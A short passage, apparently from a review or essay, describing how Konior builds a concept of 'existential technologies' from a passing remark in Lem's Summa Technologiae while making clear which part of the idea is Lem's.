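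People can also find new ideas in the *Summa* without calling them predictions. Konior develops a concept of "existential technologies" from Lem's remark that humanity has not yet grown, only its capacity for good and evil. These technologies would alter what human beings are without fitting the usual moral categories. She says that Lem made the remark in passing and never came back to it, so her readers can tell which part of the idea is his.
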